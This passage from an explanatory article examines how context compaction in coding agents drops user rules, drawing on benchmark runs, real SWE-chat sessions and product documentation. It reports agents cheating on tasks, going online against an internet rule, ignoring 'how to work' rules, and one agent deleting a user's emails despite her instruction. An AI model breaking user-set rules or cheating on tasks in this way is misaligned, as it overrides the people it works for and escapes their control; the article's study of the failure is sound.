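One possible reason is that a rule is easier to notice in a summary than in a long history, so the model copies it into the next summary. Differences between models could produce the same pattern. If one model dropped nearly every rule at once and another kept nearly all of them, the average would fall sharply in the first round and then level off. Opus also seldom reached ten compactions, so the later averages come mostly from the GPT models, and some of the apparent loss after the first round may come from Opus dropping out.

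The first summary is the most important one for developers to check. In Codex, though, the rules are often already gone by then.

### Did agents break the rules they lost?

The paper's appendix shows that only Opus usually began cheating before the first compaction. The main text says this of cheating in general and concludes that the loss of rules cannot explain it. Opus broke a rule before any compaction in 10 of its 12 runs with a violation, typically within the first 30 of about 1,400 steps, while GPT-5.4 did so in 1 of 11 and Codex in none of 10. In 15 of the 21 GPT-5.4 and Codex runs with a violation, the first one followed a summary that had dropped the rule in question.

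That timing is weak evidence too, because the GPT models' summaries nearly always lacked some rules. Salle's group therefore checked what happened after each of the 1,660 summaries in 60 runs that had no violation before the first compaction. Agents broke a rule in 23 of the 3,940 cases where a summary omitted it (0.6 percent) and in 3 of the 1,040 where a summary kept it (0.3 percent). A difference that large would arise by chance about a third of the time.

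All 26 violations involved the internet rule. The models that drop the most rules might also be the most likely to go online, which would produce a difference even if the summaries had no effect. So these runs neither confirm nor contradict Chen's finding that a missing rule causes violations. But they suggest that violations are rare when the agent has little occasion to break the rule.

Benchmark scores would not reveal the problem. When the group scored every run that broke a rule as zero, the average score fell as compactions accumulated, from 0.03 below the task average in runs with none to 0.28 below in runs with 32 or more. Without that penalty, the score stayed within 0.07 of the average. But runs with more compactions are also longer, which gives the agent more chances to break a rule, and each range of compaction counts included at most three violations per model.

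Salle's group call such benchmarks "compaction-friendly" because the goal doesn't change and the agent's work is saved on disk, so it can reread its files after its context is summarized. A rule against copying isn't recorded in those files, and the agent can often earn the same score without following it.

### Real programming sessions

The benchmarks don't capture how users change their minds and add instructions during a session. Salle's group therefore examined 44 sessions from SWE-chat, a collection of real conversations between programmers and coding agents. A model extracted 269 rules that users had stated before a compaction, and a judge checked the next summary for each rule.

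Specifications of what to build were missing 6 percent of the time. Rules about how to work and rules about what to leave alone were missing about six times as often. The last two columns of the table count only rules that became relevant again after the summary.

| Kind of rule | Missing from the summary | Broken after the summary omitted it | Broken after the summary kept it |
|---|---|---|---|
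| What to build | 6% | 0 of 0 | 10 of 45 |
| How to work | 36% | 4 of 7 | 3 of 19 |
| What to leave alone | 37% | 0 of 6 | 1 of 19 |
| All rules, including other kinds | 19% | 7 of 24 | 26 of 137 |

With a second judge, from another developer, the overall loss was higher, at 24.5 percent, but the contrast between specifications and the other two kinds was the same. Salle's group suggest that a model summarises what it needs to continue the task, and it can continue without a record of what it was told to avoid.

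Yue's instruction resembles a rule about how to work, a category that includes requests to pause for review. Agents broke 4 of the 7 such rules that the summary omitted and 3 of the 19 it kept. A gap that large would occur by chance about 6 percent of the time, and this is only one of several categories, so the result is weak evidence at most. Agents broke none of the 6 omitted rules about what to leave alone.

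The summary had kept the rule in 26 of the 33 violations, so preserving every rule would have prevented at most 7 of them, although those 7 might include more serious ones.

### What agent products preserve

Whether an instruction survives compaction in a commercial product depends largely on where the user or operator wrote it. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, reloads some instructions from files and leaves others to the summary. Its current documentation from Anthropic, together with the description in *Keeping Claude Code Refactors Consistent Across Long Sessions*, gives these rules:

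| Where the instruction is | What happens at compaction |
|---|---|
| System prompt | It stays in force |
| CLAUDE.md, an instruction file, in the project's main folder | The software reads it again from disk |
| CLAUDE.md in a subfolder, or a rule tied to particular files | The summary replaces it until the agent next opens a matching file |
| A skill (a packaged set of instructions) that the agent has used | The software restores it but may cut off the end, or drop the oldest skills |
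| A message in the conversation | It survives only as far as the summary conveys it |

After compaction, a rule tied to particular files may not be loaded when the agent needs it. Suppose a rule forbids deleting anything in a certain folder and loads when the agent reads, writes or edits a file there. The agent could delete the whole folder with a command, without opening any of its files, and so might never see the rule. If a rule has to persist, Anthropic advises users to move it to the main CLAUDE.md or remove its restriction to certain files.

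Anthropic's *Explore the context window* lists what the conversation summary should keep: the user's requests and intent, technical concepts, important code, errors, pending tasks and current work. A standing rule could count as intent, but the list has no separate item for such rules. Users can also start compaction themselves and tell the model what to focus on, but this helps preserve a rule only if they remember it at that moment.

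OpenClaw similarly separates instruction files from the conversation. A guide by VelvetShark explains that files such as AGENTS.md and MEMORY.md survive compaction because the software loads them from disk, whereas compaction can shorten the conversation. Even before Yue's incident, OpenClaw could give the agent a turn to save notes before compaction, but this preserves a rule only if the model recognises it as worth saving. Yue's agent wrote her rule into MEMORY.md after deleting her emails.

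Some software cuts text without writing a summary. Docker's agent software lets developers limit the size of each tool result and removes the middle of any result that exceeds the limit. It can also replace the content of old tool calls with a placeholder. If the agent read a policy from a file, as in Gamage's debugging sessions, either method could remove it.

Instruction files suit permanent rules better than temporary ones. If a temporary rule such as Yue's were in one, it would come back after each compaction, as a pinned rule does, until someone edited the file.
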